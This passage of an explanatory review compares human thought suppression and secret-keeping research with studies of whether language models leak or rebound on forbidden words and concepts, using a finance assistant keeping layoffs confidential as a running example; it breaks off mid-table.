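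*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, earlier material disrupted memory for later material more than the other way round. People who learn pairs of words typically show the opposite pattern.

*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the problem to standard attention having no mechanism for suppressing outdated entries. This slightly overstates the case, because a head can score an old entry so low that its weight is close to zero. But the entry remains in the context window, and the network has to suppress it again at every token.

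In the n-back task, a person or model sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave this task to 15 open models, the largest with 14 billion weights. Gong measured performance with d′, which is zero when a model reports a match equally often for matches and non-matches. Median d′ fell from 2.57 at n = 1 to 0.91 at n = 4. Most errors involved lures, letters that match one at the wrong distance. At n = 2, the models wrongly accepted 79% of lures one place off, but only 4% of other non-matches.

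Poor scores on this task do not always indicate a memory limit. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) reports that weaker models sometimes drift into a different task, such as comparing each letter with the one just before it. Gong checked for this and found signs of it in only 14 of 90 cases.

The errors do not seem to come from diluted attention. In 84% to 93% of the cases where the model missed a match, the important heads gave the right position at least as much weight as its neighbours. When a model wrongly reported a match on a lure, a matching letter at the wrong distance, its heads had usually favoured the lure, as one would expect from heads that attend to matching letters. But the model's internal vectors still contained the information that the distance was wrong, and its answer made little use of it. With n at two, a simple classifier using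 those vectors classed 95% of these lure errors correctly.

Gong then altered the models while they ran. Making the most important attention heads concentrate their weight more sharply raised d′ by only 0.05, while removing half of the information about which letters were in the other positions raised it by 0.60. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the removal raised d′ from 1.60 to 3.38 when n was three. It can't be used as a fix, because the experimenter has to know the right position in advance, but it shows that competing content caused much of the failure.

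This failure isn't inherent to the transformer design. Gong trained small two-layer transformers on the task, and with suitable position encodings they did well at every n. The first layer can copy the earlier letter to the current position, and the second can compare the two. The 15 models came from the older GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, so current models may have learned to separate such items better.

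Similarity doesn't always hurt either. Gupta and colleagues found that similar distractors lowered accuracy in mathematics and analogies but not in chains of reasoning, where the names in the question identified the right chain. In the programming tests of Chang and colleagues, interruptions from the same part of the software lowered scores by 8.1 points and those from elsewhere by 14.9, the opposite of what we would expect from crosstalk. However, the two groups contained different tasks, and work on nearby code may have taught the agents something useful. Similar material seems to do harm when the model has to tell items apart and has few cues for doing so.

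### Too little room to reason

A limit on written reasoning is the closest thing a model has to a deadline. It matters most for problems that need more consecutive steps than the model can do in one forward pass. But more reasoning doesn't always help. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero.

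Three tested models could nevertheless follow pointer chains several times longer than the rows they could count. A model can write down the name of the current pointer and find it again in the text. It can also write "41", but nothing marks the forty-first item in a row of identical ones, so it can't tell where to resume. By this account, written reasoning helps a model keep track of anything it can label. It can therefore help a model check a draft for references to the layoffs, since the model can write down what is secret and compare each sentence with it. If a long report uses up tokens available for reasoning, fewer will remain for that check.

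### Which human theories have a counterpart

A transformer has no counterpart to the bottleneck in human decision-making. Its fixed depth limits how many calculations it can do in sequence in one pass, but it can run two short calculations in the same pass. Gong's title means something different by "readout bottleneck", which is the point where competing content corrupts an answer. Written reasoning comes closest to a queue, because a model that writes out both its budget planning and its check for the secret has to do one before the other.

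Capacity sharing has a partial counterpart in a transformer. The attention weights in each head add up to a fixed sum, but each head has its own sum, and the model recalculates the weights for every token, so work on one token leaves no less for the next. The model's vectors also have a limited size, which could restrict how much information they carry at once. But if either limit acted like a general shortage of capacity, any hard second task should do harm, and in the controlled tests many such tasks did little.

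A transformer has no obvious counterpart to separate supplies of attention for verbal and spatial work. Its attention heads specialise, but words, numbers and grids all become the same kind of vector and pass through the same layers. None of these experiments compared equally hard verbal and spatial tasks, so they don't rule out separate supplies.

Crosstalk has the clearest counterpart in transformers. Different tasks use the same vectors and weights, outdated values and misplaced rules appear in answers, and removing the competing content restores much of the lost performance. Training can reduce this interference, so it will probably vary between models. If it affects secrets in the same way, the assistant should be more likely to accidentally reveal the layoffs while drafting a staffing budget than an equally long and difficult report on parking.

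## Does trying not to mention something make people mention it?

It can, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. Studies find fairly dependably that cognitive load makes it harder for people to keep a thought out of mind. There is less evidence that the attempt itself backfires, leaving people worse off than if they hadn't tried.

Most of this research concerns thoughts, not speech. An employee who thinks about the layoffs while chatting about desks hasn't leaked anything. But a thought that keeps coming to mind has more chances to affect what the employee says.

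### Wegner's two processes

Dostoevsky wrote that anyone who tries not to think of a polar bear will think of it constantly. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to try not to think of a white bear for several minutes, and to ring a bell whenever they said "white bear" or it came to mind. In the usual version of the experiment, a second group tries to think of the bear from the start. Both groups then try to think of it, which shows whether suppressing the thought earlier made it more frequent. Psychologists call such an increase a rebound.

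Wegner's 1994 ironic process theory holds that suppressing a thought takes two processes. The operating process is a deliberate search for something else to think about, such as holiday plans, and it needs mental capacity. Meanwhile, a monitoring process searches for the forbidden thought, so that the person can notice a failure and look for a new distraction. It is automatic and needs very little capacity, but it keeps the mind sensitive to anything connected with white bears.

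When people have capacity to spare, the operating process fills their minds with other things, and the monitor rarely detects a thought of the bear. Load takes capacity away from the operating process but leaves the monitor running, so people are still sensitive to the forbidden thought but have fewer distractions to displace it. Wegner predicted that people under load would think of the bear even more than people who were trying to think of it, which is known as the ironic effect.

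Load should also disrupt people who are trying to think of the bear. Their operating process searches for thoughts of the bear while their monitor searches for any other thought, so their minds should wander off the subject when they are busy.

### What happens under load

Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, combined 31 studies published between 1987 and 2015. All of them compared people who suppressed a thought with people who concentrated on it. Because the studies measured thoughts in different ways, Wang and colleagues converted the results to a common scale:

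d = (suppressors' average − concentrators' average) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

A positive d means that the suppressors had the thought more often, or that it came to mind more readily.

During suppression, d was −1.38 in the studies without load and +0.34 in those with it, which is the pattern Wegner predicted. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen suppressor would have the thought more than a randomly chosen concentrator about 16% of the time without load and about 60% of the time with it.

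The result under load rests on only seven comparisons and 355 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.61. Most of the studies that imposed load had no condition without it, so Wang and colleagues were comparing different sets of studies, which may have differed in other ways. The loads also varied, from memorising a number to enduring pain, and no study tested the effect for longer than ten minutes. Wegner suspected that the operating process becomes more automatic with time. If so, someone who has kept a secret for weeks might be less vulnerable to load.

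The choice of measure may also matter. The studies that found an ironic effect under load mostly used indirect measures, such as how quickly people respond to words related to the thought. The one study that didn't find it asked people to report their own thoughts, and people may under-report a thought they were supposed to avoid. But indirect measures often fail to correlate with self-reports, as Niczyporuk (2025) points out in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, so it isn't clear what the indirect ones measure.

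### Compared with whom?

The effect of +0.34 compares people suppressing a thought with people trying to have it, so it doesn't mean that busy people would have done better not to suppress the thought. Suppose that without load, concentrators think of the bear ten times in five minutes and suppressors four times. Under load, the concentrators lose track and think of it six times, while the suppressors slip and think of it seven times. The suppressors now think of it more than the concentrators do, but over half of the change in the gap came from the concentrators thinking of it less.

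Testing whether the attempt backfires would require a third group, equally busy, with no instruction about bears. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out comparisons with people who could think about anything they liked, because such people have no goal to fail at and Wegner's theory is about people who end up doing the opposite of what they intend. That makes sense for testing the theory, but an employee with a secret needs to know whether suppressing it is better than doing nothing.

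Suppression without load is also less impressive than it looks from the figure of −1.38. That figure compares people avoiding a thought with people seeking it, so the avoiders should have the thought less often. Small studies also tend to be published when their results are dramatic. When Wang and colleagues corrected for this, the figure shrank to −0.53, which was still clearly different from zero.

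The same correction eliminated the rebound effect. Before the correction, people who had suppressed a thought had it slightly more often afterwards than people who had concentrated on it all along (d = 0.19). The corrected estimate was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Wang and colleagues warn that the correction works poorly when results vary as much as these do. However, Niczyporuk calculates that the effect was reversed in 46% of Wang and colleagues' comparisons and in 18% of those in an earlier meta-analysis. There is little reason to expect an employee who spends the morning trying not to think about the layoffs to be preoccupied with them by the afternoon.

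### When suppression works

Niczyporuk argues that healthy people can suppress thoughts effectively, and relies largely on a different procedure called think/no-think. People first learn several dozen pairs of words. They then see the first word from some of the pairs and either recall the second or keep it out of mind. Finally, they take a surprise test on all the pairs. They remember the words they suppressed less well than words from pairs that did not appear in the middle phase.

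This forgetting persists when experimenters pay for each correct answer, so people aren't merely withholding the words. It also appears, though less reliably, when the test uses a new cue. Someone who suppressed "roach" may fail to produce it in response to "insect – r", which suggests that suppression weakened the memory as well as its link to the first cue. Two meta-analyses found a small to moderate effect in healthy people, and one of them found no significant effect in people with psychological disorders or symptoms. Some laboratories have failed to reproduce the effect, and a large replication across many sites was still under way in late 2025.

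In the white bear experiment, people have to avoid one thought for minutes at a time, and the instructions name it. In think/no-think, they have to avoid each of about a dozen words for a few seconds at a time, and the experimenter doesn't show them the word while they suppress it. Anderson and Huddleston argue that naming the thought undermines the task, since people have to remember what they are supposed not to think about. Niczyporuk replies that people usually manage to avoid the bear when they aren't busy, so naming it can't make the task impossible.

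The colleague's question about desks is rather like a cue in think/no-think, because it is connected with the layoffs and the employee needs to respond without dwelling on them. But the employee also has to remember the layoff figure for the report and say something in reply, whereas a think/no-think participant can stay silent. The standard procedure also has no second task, so its success doesn't contradict Wegner's prediction about busy people.

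### Is it the load?

Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, question Wegner's explanation of how load undermines suppression. In some of the experiments, people had to suppress a word, listen to other words and respond with associations. Each time they switched to listening or responding, they had to stop suppressing, and returning to it takes time and causes errors. On this account, the forbidden thought returns because switching keeps interrupting suppression, so a load that didn't require switching might not bring the thought back.

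They also point out that "try not to think" is ambiguous. One person may try to block the thought directly, while another hums a tune or daydreams about dinner, and these strategies probably take different amounts of effort. Telling people to ring a bell "every time" the bear comes to mind also implies that it will come up.

The objection about switching is strongest for tasks that require frequent responses. It is less convincing for people who only have to remember a number, though they may still switch between rehearsing the number and avoiding the thought. The distinction makes little practical difference for the employee, because writing a report while answering questions requires switching constantly.

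Wallaert, Ward and Mann (2023), in *Taming the white bear*, tested another explanation based on reactance, the tendency to want something more when someone forbids it. Perhaps being told not to think of a bear creates an urge to do so, and load makes that urge harder to resist.

In one experiment, 108 students had to write down their thoughts for five minutes and tick a column whenever they thought of a white bear. They also had to remember either a one-digit or a nine-digit number. Half received the standard instruction, and the other half received the same instruction with "of course if you need to, feel free" added.

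| Instruction | Average bear thoughts, one digit | Average bear thoughts, nine digits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.19 | 6.00 |
| With permission to think of the bear | 2.77 | 3.19 |

The longer number nearly doubled the bear thoughts under the standard instruction but made no significant difference for students given permission. The two groups with nine digits recalled the number equally well, so those with permission hadn't simply neglected it.

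However, participants with permission may have tried less hard to avoid the bear. In a separate sample of 339 students, those with permission rated their effort at 4.53 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.23 for the others. Wallaert and colleagues suggest that they needed less effort because suppression was easier. That is possible, but under Wegner's theory someone who tries less hard may also set up a weaker monitor, so the result doesn't rule out the theory. The evidence that permission changed the effect of load is also modest (p = 0.040).

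If reactance does cause much of the problem, it matters whether people accept the reason for keeping a secret. An employee who agrees that the news should wait until March should feel little urge to rebel. Laboratory participants have no reason of their own to avoid thinking about white bears, so experiments may exaggerate the problem for people like this employee.

The experiment is also more direct evidence about load than the meta-analysis. It compared suppressors with other suppressors and assigned the load at random, so the increase from 3.19 to 6.00 can't have come from concentrators losing their concentration. This shows that load can undermine suppression. But because every student was trying to suppress the thought to some degree, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have thought of bears less if nobody had mentioned them.

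### From thoughts to speech

*Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!* (Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira, 2006), a study of speech, did include the missing comparison. Pairs of people played a game with simple shapes. Both players could see most of the shapes, but the speaker hid one from the listener. The speaker then described one of the shapes they could both see, and both players scored a point if the listener picked the right one.

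If the speaker had to describe a triangle and the hidden object was a larger triangle, "the triangle" would have been enough, because the listener could see only one. A speaker who said "the small triangle" gave the listener reason to suspect that a larger one was hidden.

For half of the game, speakers also had to conceal what the hidden object was, and the listener could earn extra points by guessing it. This gave speakers a reason to avoid the adjective, yet they used it more often than they did without the instruction.

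Such references were fairly rare overall. *Salient in the mind, salient in prosody* (Kaland, Krahmer and Swerts, 2011) reports that speakers mentioned size in about 10% of their descriptions when the hidden object differed from the target only in size, and in about 1% when it had a different shape. Kaland and colleagues repeated the experiment with 42 Dutch speakers and added objects that differed in colour. When the hidden object differed in size, the instruction to conceal raised the use of size adjectives from 36% to 52%. When it differed in colour, the instruction raised the use of colour adjectives from 56% to 69%.

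Their base rates were much higher than in the original study, perhaps because every display contained a contrast in size or colour. People also often add unnecessary adjectives, but a fixed habit of doing so can't explain the increase, because each speaker played both with and without the instruction. The instruction also didn't just make people wordier, because when the hidden object differed in size, speakers told to conceal it did not mention colour significantly more often.

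The secret may also have affected how the speakers sounded. When they were concealing an object, they said the adjective at a higher pitch relative to the noun, and 13 listeners rated the adjective as more prominent. But Kaland and colleagues compared these recordings with ones in which both players could see everything, so the change in pitch could have come from the object being hidden from one player rather than from the instruction to keep it secret.

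### Does wanting to conceal it help?

Low stakes don't seem to explain why people leak in such a game. Wardlow Lane and Liersch (2012, also titled *Can you keep a secret?*, like Holtzman and West's paper) offered speakers money to keep the information confidential. Speakers revealed it most often when they were both told to keep it confidential and offered money to do so, and their partners were able to use what they learned at the speakers' expense. Wardlow Lane's dissertation, *Not saying what's on your mind*, describes the same pattern when the game was presented as a sale and sellers could gain money by being discreet.

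Wardlow Lane and colleagues explain the results by salience, meaning how strongly something stands out to the speaker. Ordering or paying speakers to conceal the large triangle draws their attention to it. The triangle in view then looks small by comparison, so they call it small. In other experiments in the dissertation, speakers referred to hidden objects more often when something else had made those objects salient, even though the extra word could confuse the listener.

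According to ironic process theory, an order to conceal the object could make it salient because the monitor has to keep searching for it. But any instruction that mentions the hidden object might have the same effect, even one unrelated to secrecy. Speakers may also not have realised that "small" would give anything away. Telling them to avoid adjectives would help to separate these explanations, since they would then know exactly which words to leave out.

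The effect of salience has not replicated consistently. In *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018) used a similar game in two experiments, with 90 and 103 pairs. They compared hidden objects of the same shape as the target, which they assumed would stand out more, with hidden objects of a different shape. In the first experiment, speakers used the revealing adjective 43% of the time when the shapes matched and 40% when they differed. In the second, the rates were 35% and 31%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

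Reminding speakers what their partner could see didn't reliably help either. In the first experiment, they used the adjective 45% of the time with a reminder before each description and 50% without one. In the second, they used it 28% of the time with a reminder and 32% without. In the first experiment, 59 of the 90 speakers followed one rule throughout, either mentioning every contrast in size and colour or using no adjectives at all. Much of what looks like leakage in these games may therefore be a habit of describing things fully.

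Damen and colleagues never told speakers to keep the object secret, so they tested the explanation for the backfire, not the backfire itself. Kaland's replication supports the backfire, but the experiments on payment come from the original researchers, and the dissertation and the published papers may overlap. All of these studies also look at only one kind of trace, an unnecessary adjective, which is a much subtler failure than telling a colleague about the layoffs.

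### Checking words before saying them

People also seem to check words before saying them, and can sometimes stop a word even after the thought has come to mind. Psychologists attribute this to a speech monitor, which checks the words a speaker is about to say, whereas Wegner's monitor searches for the forbidden thought.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments that provoke slips of the tongue. *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words* describes a procedure in which people silently read word pairs such as "barred dorm" and "bought dog", then say "darn bore" aloud. The earlier pairs prepare them to say a word starting with "b" and then one starting with "d", so they sometimes say "barn door". People make fewer of these slips when the result would be a taboo phrase. Since the sounds are equally easy to swap, people apparently detect the embarrassing phrase before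 saying it.

*How Do Speakers Resist Distraction?* reports two experiments in which people named pictures while ignoring a printed word. They made fewer errors when the distracting word was taboo than when it was neutral, but took longer to name the picture. Simply inhibiting all irrelevant words wouldn't explain why the taboo ones led to fewer errors. If people check words before saying them, and check embarrassing words more strictly, that would explain both results. Alternatively, taboo words may shock people into slowing down, and they may make fewer errors because they are slower.

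Unlike a taboo word, a word that gives away a secret may be ordinary. "Layoffs" is forbidden only with certain listeners, so the employee has to remember who is asking in order to catch it. If the speech monitor can take the listener into account, it should stop many outright disclosures, though with a short delay. It would be much less useful against a word like "small", which is harmless in itself and reveals something only to a listener who wonders why the speaker included it. This may be why an order to conceal something can increase traces of it without making people blurt it out.

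## Does telling a language model not to mention something backfire?

Telling a language model not to mention something usually doesn't backfire. In the most direct test, forbidding a word made the model more likely to use it in only about one prompt in six. Forbidden concepts stay active inside the network, but that alone doesn't make a model resemble a person trying not to think of a white bear.

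Suppose three copies of the assistant write to staff about the new desks. One is told to discuss the layoffs, one is told not to mention them, and one has never read about them. In an ironic effect, the concept of layoffs is most active in the copy told not to mention them. In residual activation, the concept is less active in that copy than in the one told to discuss them, but more active than in the one that never read about them. Researchers have compared both results to the white bear, but Wegner's theory predicts an ironic effect, and only under load.

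We can't tell from either result what the model will write. For that, we need to know whether banning a word makes the model more likely to write it.

### Forbidding the obvious answer

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, complete 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is" with a single word. Rana compared the probability of the natural answer with and without an instruction not to use that word.

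When the answer's probability started at 80% or more, the ban lowered it by about 56 percentage points on average, though the model still used the word in 44% of its answers. When it started below 20%, as it did on 1,004 prompts, the ban hardly changed the average probability, and the model used the word 5% of the time. The word's probability fell by about 2 points on the 942 of these prompts where the model's preferred answer left the word out, but rose by 41 points on the other 62.

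The ban may have raised the target word's probability by giving the answer away. Rana kept only prompts for which a newer model gave the target word as its best answer without being shown it. If Qwen hadn't found the answer by itself, the ban supplied it. A ban could also reveal a secret to a model when the secret answers someone's question. A model that has never seen the budget could infer from "do not mention the layoffs" why nobody is ordering desks. The finance assistant has already read about the layoffs, so naming them in the ban adds little.

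Across all the prompts, the ban raised the banned word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model's preferred answer broke the ban and in 13% of the cases where it complied. In the other 73% of cases where the answer broke the ban, the ban lowered the probability too little or not at all.

Rana also replaced the model's internal vector at the point of answering with the one from the same prompt without the ban. In the late layers, this made the forbidden word more likely where the ban had worked and less likely where it had failed, so in the failures the ban itself had apparently pushed the model towards the word. However, Rana spread the test prompts evenly over the range of starting probabilities, which gave extra weight to the rare failures with a low starting probability, in which the ban typically backfires.

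### When filler stands in for load

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) conclude that language models do show an ironic rebound. They gave 5,000 prompts to nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt contained a topic and an instruction such as "do not mention sheep", followed by 0 to 1,024 tokens of filler. Some filler continued the topic (cows and pigs, for a prompt about farm animals), some was grammatical but nearly meaningless, and some repeated what the prompt had already covered. They then measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next, without having the models write an answer.

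They scored rebound in bits:

rebound = log₂ p(word after this much filler) − average log₂ p(word after the longest fillers)

The longest fillers are the top 5% by length for each model. Mann and colleagues reason that the ban has worn off after so much text, leaving the word at its natural probability. But filler about cows and pigs may itself make "sheep" more or less likely. The average score at that length is also zero by construction, so any rebound must disappear as load reaches its maximum.

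Suppose "sheep" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 straight after the ban and 1 in 8,000 after the longest filler. The rebound is 3 bits. But if the same short prompt without the ban gives "sheep" a probability of 1 in 500, the ban has halved the word's probability. Models tend to reuse words they have just read, so a positive rebound may reflect only how recently the word appeared.

Mann and colleagues define another score that would show this. It subtracts the word's log-probability after the ban from its log-probability after a neutral prompt with the same amount of filler, so a negative value means the ban made the word more likely. But the rebound they report is based on the comparison with the longest fillers. Even a comparison with the neutral prompt can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of naming it, because the neutral prompt does neither. Separating them would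 require a third prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding the word.

The filler also differs from human cognitive load. It comes between the ban and the measurement, like a delay, and the model doesn't have to do anything with it. Wegner expected load to increase intrusions because it weakens the search for distractions but not the monitor. Here, rebound mostly fell as filler got longer, although Mann and colleagues write that it intensifies. In eight of the nine models, it had fallen to half its peak before filler length reached its 25th percentile. The exception, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little rebound to begin with.

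Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, also had no training in following instructions, so they processed "do not mention sheep" mostly as text about sheep rather than as a command.

### Attention heads that lower repeated words

Mann and colleagues looked for a mechanism by switching off each of the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct in turn. They reported that 26.7% of the heads raised the forbidden word's probability, 29.7% lowered it and the rest made little difference. The strongest heads of both kinds were mostly in the middle layers. This could be a contest between suppression and intrusion, but the same heads might raise or lower the probability of any word that had recently appeared. Repeating the test with prompts that mention the word without forbidding it would help distinguish between these explanations.

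Some attention heads do lower the scores of repeated words. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering the word's score, which makes "war" more likely. This process accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

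Mann and colleagues describe this attention head as reducing the probability of forbidden words, but it responds to repetition whether or not a word is forbidden. It should act on "sheep" after "please mention sheep" as well as after "do not mention sheep". It also makes the word less likely, whereas Wegner proposed a monitor that brings the forbidden thought back.

A network can favour a word simply because it has already appeared, and it learns to do so early. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested versions of the Pythia models saved during training. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go shopping, John hands someone a drink, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. Early in training, the smallest of the three main models preferred Mary to John only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This was partly because some attention heads copied the repeated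 name. A head that makes the repeated name less likely became effective only later. Putting the final version of this head into the early models produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

### What a probe finds

A ban might reduce a concept's activity inside a model, or only keep it out of the text. To find out which, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vector h and estimates the probability that a concept is present:

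score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

They fitted w and b using sentences that contained the concept and similar ones that didn't. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", followed by "Include white bear in the description", "Do not mention white bear" or no further instruction. The table gives the probes' average scores over 17 concepts, measured only at the positions associated with each concept.

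| Position in the network | Not mentioned | Forbidden | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Layer 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Layer 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Layer 32 (the last) | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

In most layers, the forbidden concept scored slightly below the requested one and far above the one that the prompt didn't mention, which is residual activation. But most of the gap between the forbidden and unmentioned concepts already exists before the first layer, where a vector represents little more than which token it is. The words "white bear" are the same in the request and the ban, so they get the same score there. Much of what the probes detect is that two of the prompts contain those words.

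In a few early layers, the concept scored higher when it was forbidden than when it was requested or not mentioned. When the probes read only the last position, the scores at layer 3 were 0.67 after a ban, 0.37 after a request and 0.39 with no mention. However, the ban ends with "white bear" and the request ends with "in the description", so the difference in wording could explain the result.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also tried bans that described the concept without naming it, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". They ran this version on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B as well. Averaged across layers, the scores again fell in between:

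| Model | Not mentioned | Forbidden by description | Requested by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The ban described the concept without naming it, so the name can't explain these results. But a description that identifies a concept also brings it to mind, as a riddle does. Comparing the ban with a request that used the same description would have shown how much the ban itself contributed.

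A high score means only that a simple classifier can recover the concept from the model's vectors. The model may not use this information or be likely to say the word. In Gong's n-back experiment, a classifier could recover the right answer from the vectors of models that had just given the wrong one.

The attention results are harder to interpret. On average, Llama's heads gave the concept's words 1.0% of their attention after a ban and 1.2% after a request. Some middle-layer heads attended to those words more after a ban, the strongest by 6.8 percentage points. These heads might be part of a monitor, but the forbidden words also came at the very end of the prompt, and some heads may favour recent text. Rana's experiment is another reason not to read too much into attention, since Qwen attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 93% of its successes as well as 90% of its failures.

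Ramnauth and Scassellati report that no text written under a ban named the forbidden concept, but they excluded texts that did from their analyses of the ban. They analysed 375 texts written under the direct ban and 408 written under instructions that didn't mention the concept. Of those 408, 10% named it anyway. If all 33 missing texts named the concept, the rate under the ban was about 8%, and the ban achieved very little.

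### Copying a sentence while not thinking of aquariums

Anthropic ran the closest equivalent of Wegner's experiment. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models had to copy a sentence and, while doing so, either think or not think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Because the copied sentence is the same in both cases, any difference has to be internal. The researchers measured it with cosine similarity:

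similarity = (h · v) ÷ (length of h × length of v)

Here h is the model's vector at one position in the copied sentence, and v is a vector that represents aquariums. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors for words that weren't in the prompt provided a baseline.

Every model represented the word more strongly after "think" than after "don't think", but most still represented it above the baseline after "don't think". In the older Claude 3 models, the representation was above the baseline even in the final layer, where it could influence the next token. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, it had faded by that layer.

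The models were responding to the instruction, not merely to a negative word near "aquariums". Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums, or for not thinking about them, worked about as well as a direct order. Adding "don't" to a remark such as "I often think about aquariums" made much less difference, or none.

Anthropic later repeated the comparison with a different measure in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a "lens" that lists the words an internal vector makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later. The concept appeared in the lens in a substantial share of trials after "think about X", and in far fewer, though still some, after "ignore X". They also tested a prompt with no instruction about the concept, and it almost never appeared.

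They also found that merely mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. If so, naming the concept in "ignore X" activates it, and the instruction then partly undoes this, leaving the concept less active than a bare mention would. "Don't think about X" reduced the activity less than "ignore X" did.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of this work, compares the result to people trying not to think of a white bear. But the forbidden concept was less active than the requested one, so the result shows residual activation rather than an ironic effect. Anthropic ran both sets of experiments on its own models, but Ramnauth and Scassellati found the same ordering in open models with a different method.

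### Is there a monitor?

A forbidden concept can be active in a transformer without a monitor. To process "do not mention the layoffs", the model first has to turn "layoffs" into a vector, which starts out the same whether the sentence requests the word or forbids it. Later layers combine that vector with information from "do not", but they can't simply erase it, because the model has to represent what is forbidden to comply. The word stays in the context window, where the model can draw on it for every later token.

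Researchers sometimes infer a monitoring process from the outcome alone. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies models that are given an answer and must write out reasoning without revealing it. The answer still biases what they write, and the paper attributes this to the models keeping the answer active to check each token against it. That is possible, but a model that has read the answer might show the same bias without checking anything.

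Gurnee and colleagues found more specific signs of monitoring when they compared a model before and after its training as an assistant, using 40 concepts. After "don't think about X", words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lens in 93% of trials with the trained model and "damn" appeared in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% before that training. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. The trained model may have been detecting its own lapses, but Gurnee and colleagues note that the words could be a reaction to the instruction rather than to the failure.

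The forbidden concept itself appeared in nearly every trial, before and after the training. If a monitor were keeping it active, it should have appeared less often in the untrained model, which showed much weaker signs of monitoring. But with rates this close to 100%, the test could easily have missed a difference.

Another of their results fits Wegner's theory better. In one task, the model needed its earlier-layer representation of a concept to avoid mentioning the concept, but not to name it. Suppressing a concept may therefore depend on keeping it active, as Wegner thought it did in people. But none of these experiments tested his prediction about load by making the model's other work harder.

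So far, then, models resemble people in the outcome but not in the mechanism. A forbidden concept stays more active than one that nobody raised, but in models this happens because the model reads the word, and there is no good evidence that trying to suppress it adds anything. If the finance assistant's report doesn't need the layoff figure, leaving it out of the prompt is therefore safer than including it with a ban. If the report does need the figure, the ban will probably do more good than harm, since the model has to read about the layoffs anyway.

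## Can a model write as though it did not know the secret?

A model usually can't write as though it did not know the secret if it has much freedom over what to write. An instruction can keep the secret word out of the text, but the secret still affects which subjects and images the model picks. Telling the model to avoid the whole subject may not help, because an observer can notice what it avoids.

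Suppose the colleague asks the finance assistant for ideas for the summer trip. The assistant doesn't mention the layoffs, but it suggests only free outings and advises against paying a deposit. A colleague who already suspects cuts would learn something from those suggestions.

### Influence without a secret

Irrelevant words in a prompt can shape what models write even when nobody asks them to hide anything. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls this semantic leakage. When given the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". In another example, a model told that a man liked koalas wrote that his favourite food was eucalyptus leaves.

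To measure the effect, they also ran each prompt without the extra sentence, so that the model completed only "His favorite food is". They checked which completion was closer in meaning to "koalas". If the extra sentence had no influence, the completion that followed it would be closer 50% of the time. Over 109 prompts and 13 models, the rate was between 67% and 78% by one automatic measure. Two people who didn't know the study's purpose also judged the completions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and their average was 67%.

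The effect also appears in longer texts. GPT-4o's story about a child named Coral was full of seashells and dolphins, and its recipe for a blue pan was blueberry pancakes. Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than those without that training. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this training rewards specific, informative answers over generic ones.

Gonen and colleagues compare semantic leakage to priming in people, where a word affects how someone responds to related words afterwards. But some of the models' completions may not be mistakes. People usually assume that two consecutive sentences are related, so a person might also write that a man who likes yellow drives a yellow bus. Gonen and colleagues did not test this, because they asked people to judge the completions, not to write their own.

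### Keeping a word out of a story

Holtzman and West tested whether an instruction to keep a word secret removes this influence. They chose 15 words, including "lighthouse", "patience" and "invoice", and had each model write a story of five to eight paragraphs for each. A guesser, usually the same model, then had to pick which of two stories went with a given word. They showed the guesser every pair in both orders, because some guessers favoured whichever story came first.

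The table shows how often the guesser was right. "Don't reveal" ruled out mentions and hints, while "actively hide" ruled out any associated themes or imagery. The last column shows what the "actively hide" score would be if someone reversed every answer.

| Model | Don't reveal | Actively hide | Actively hide, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
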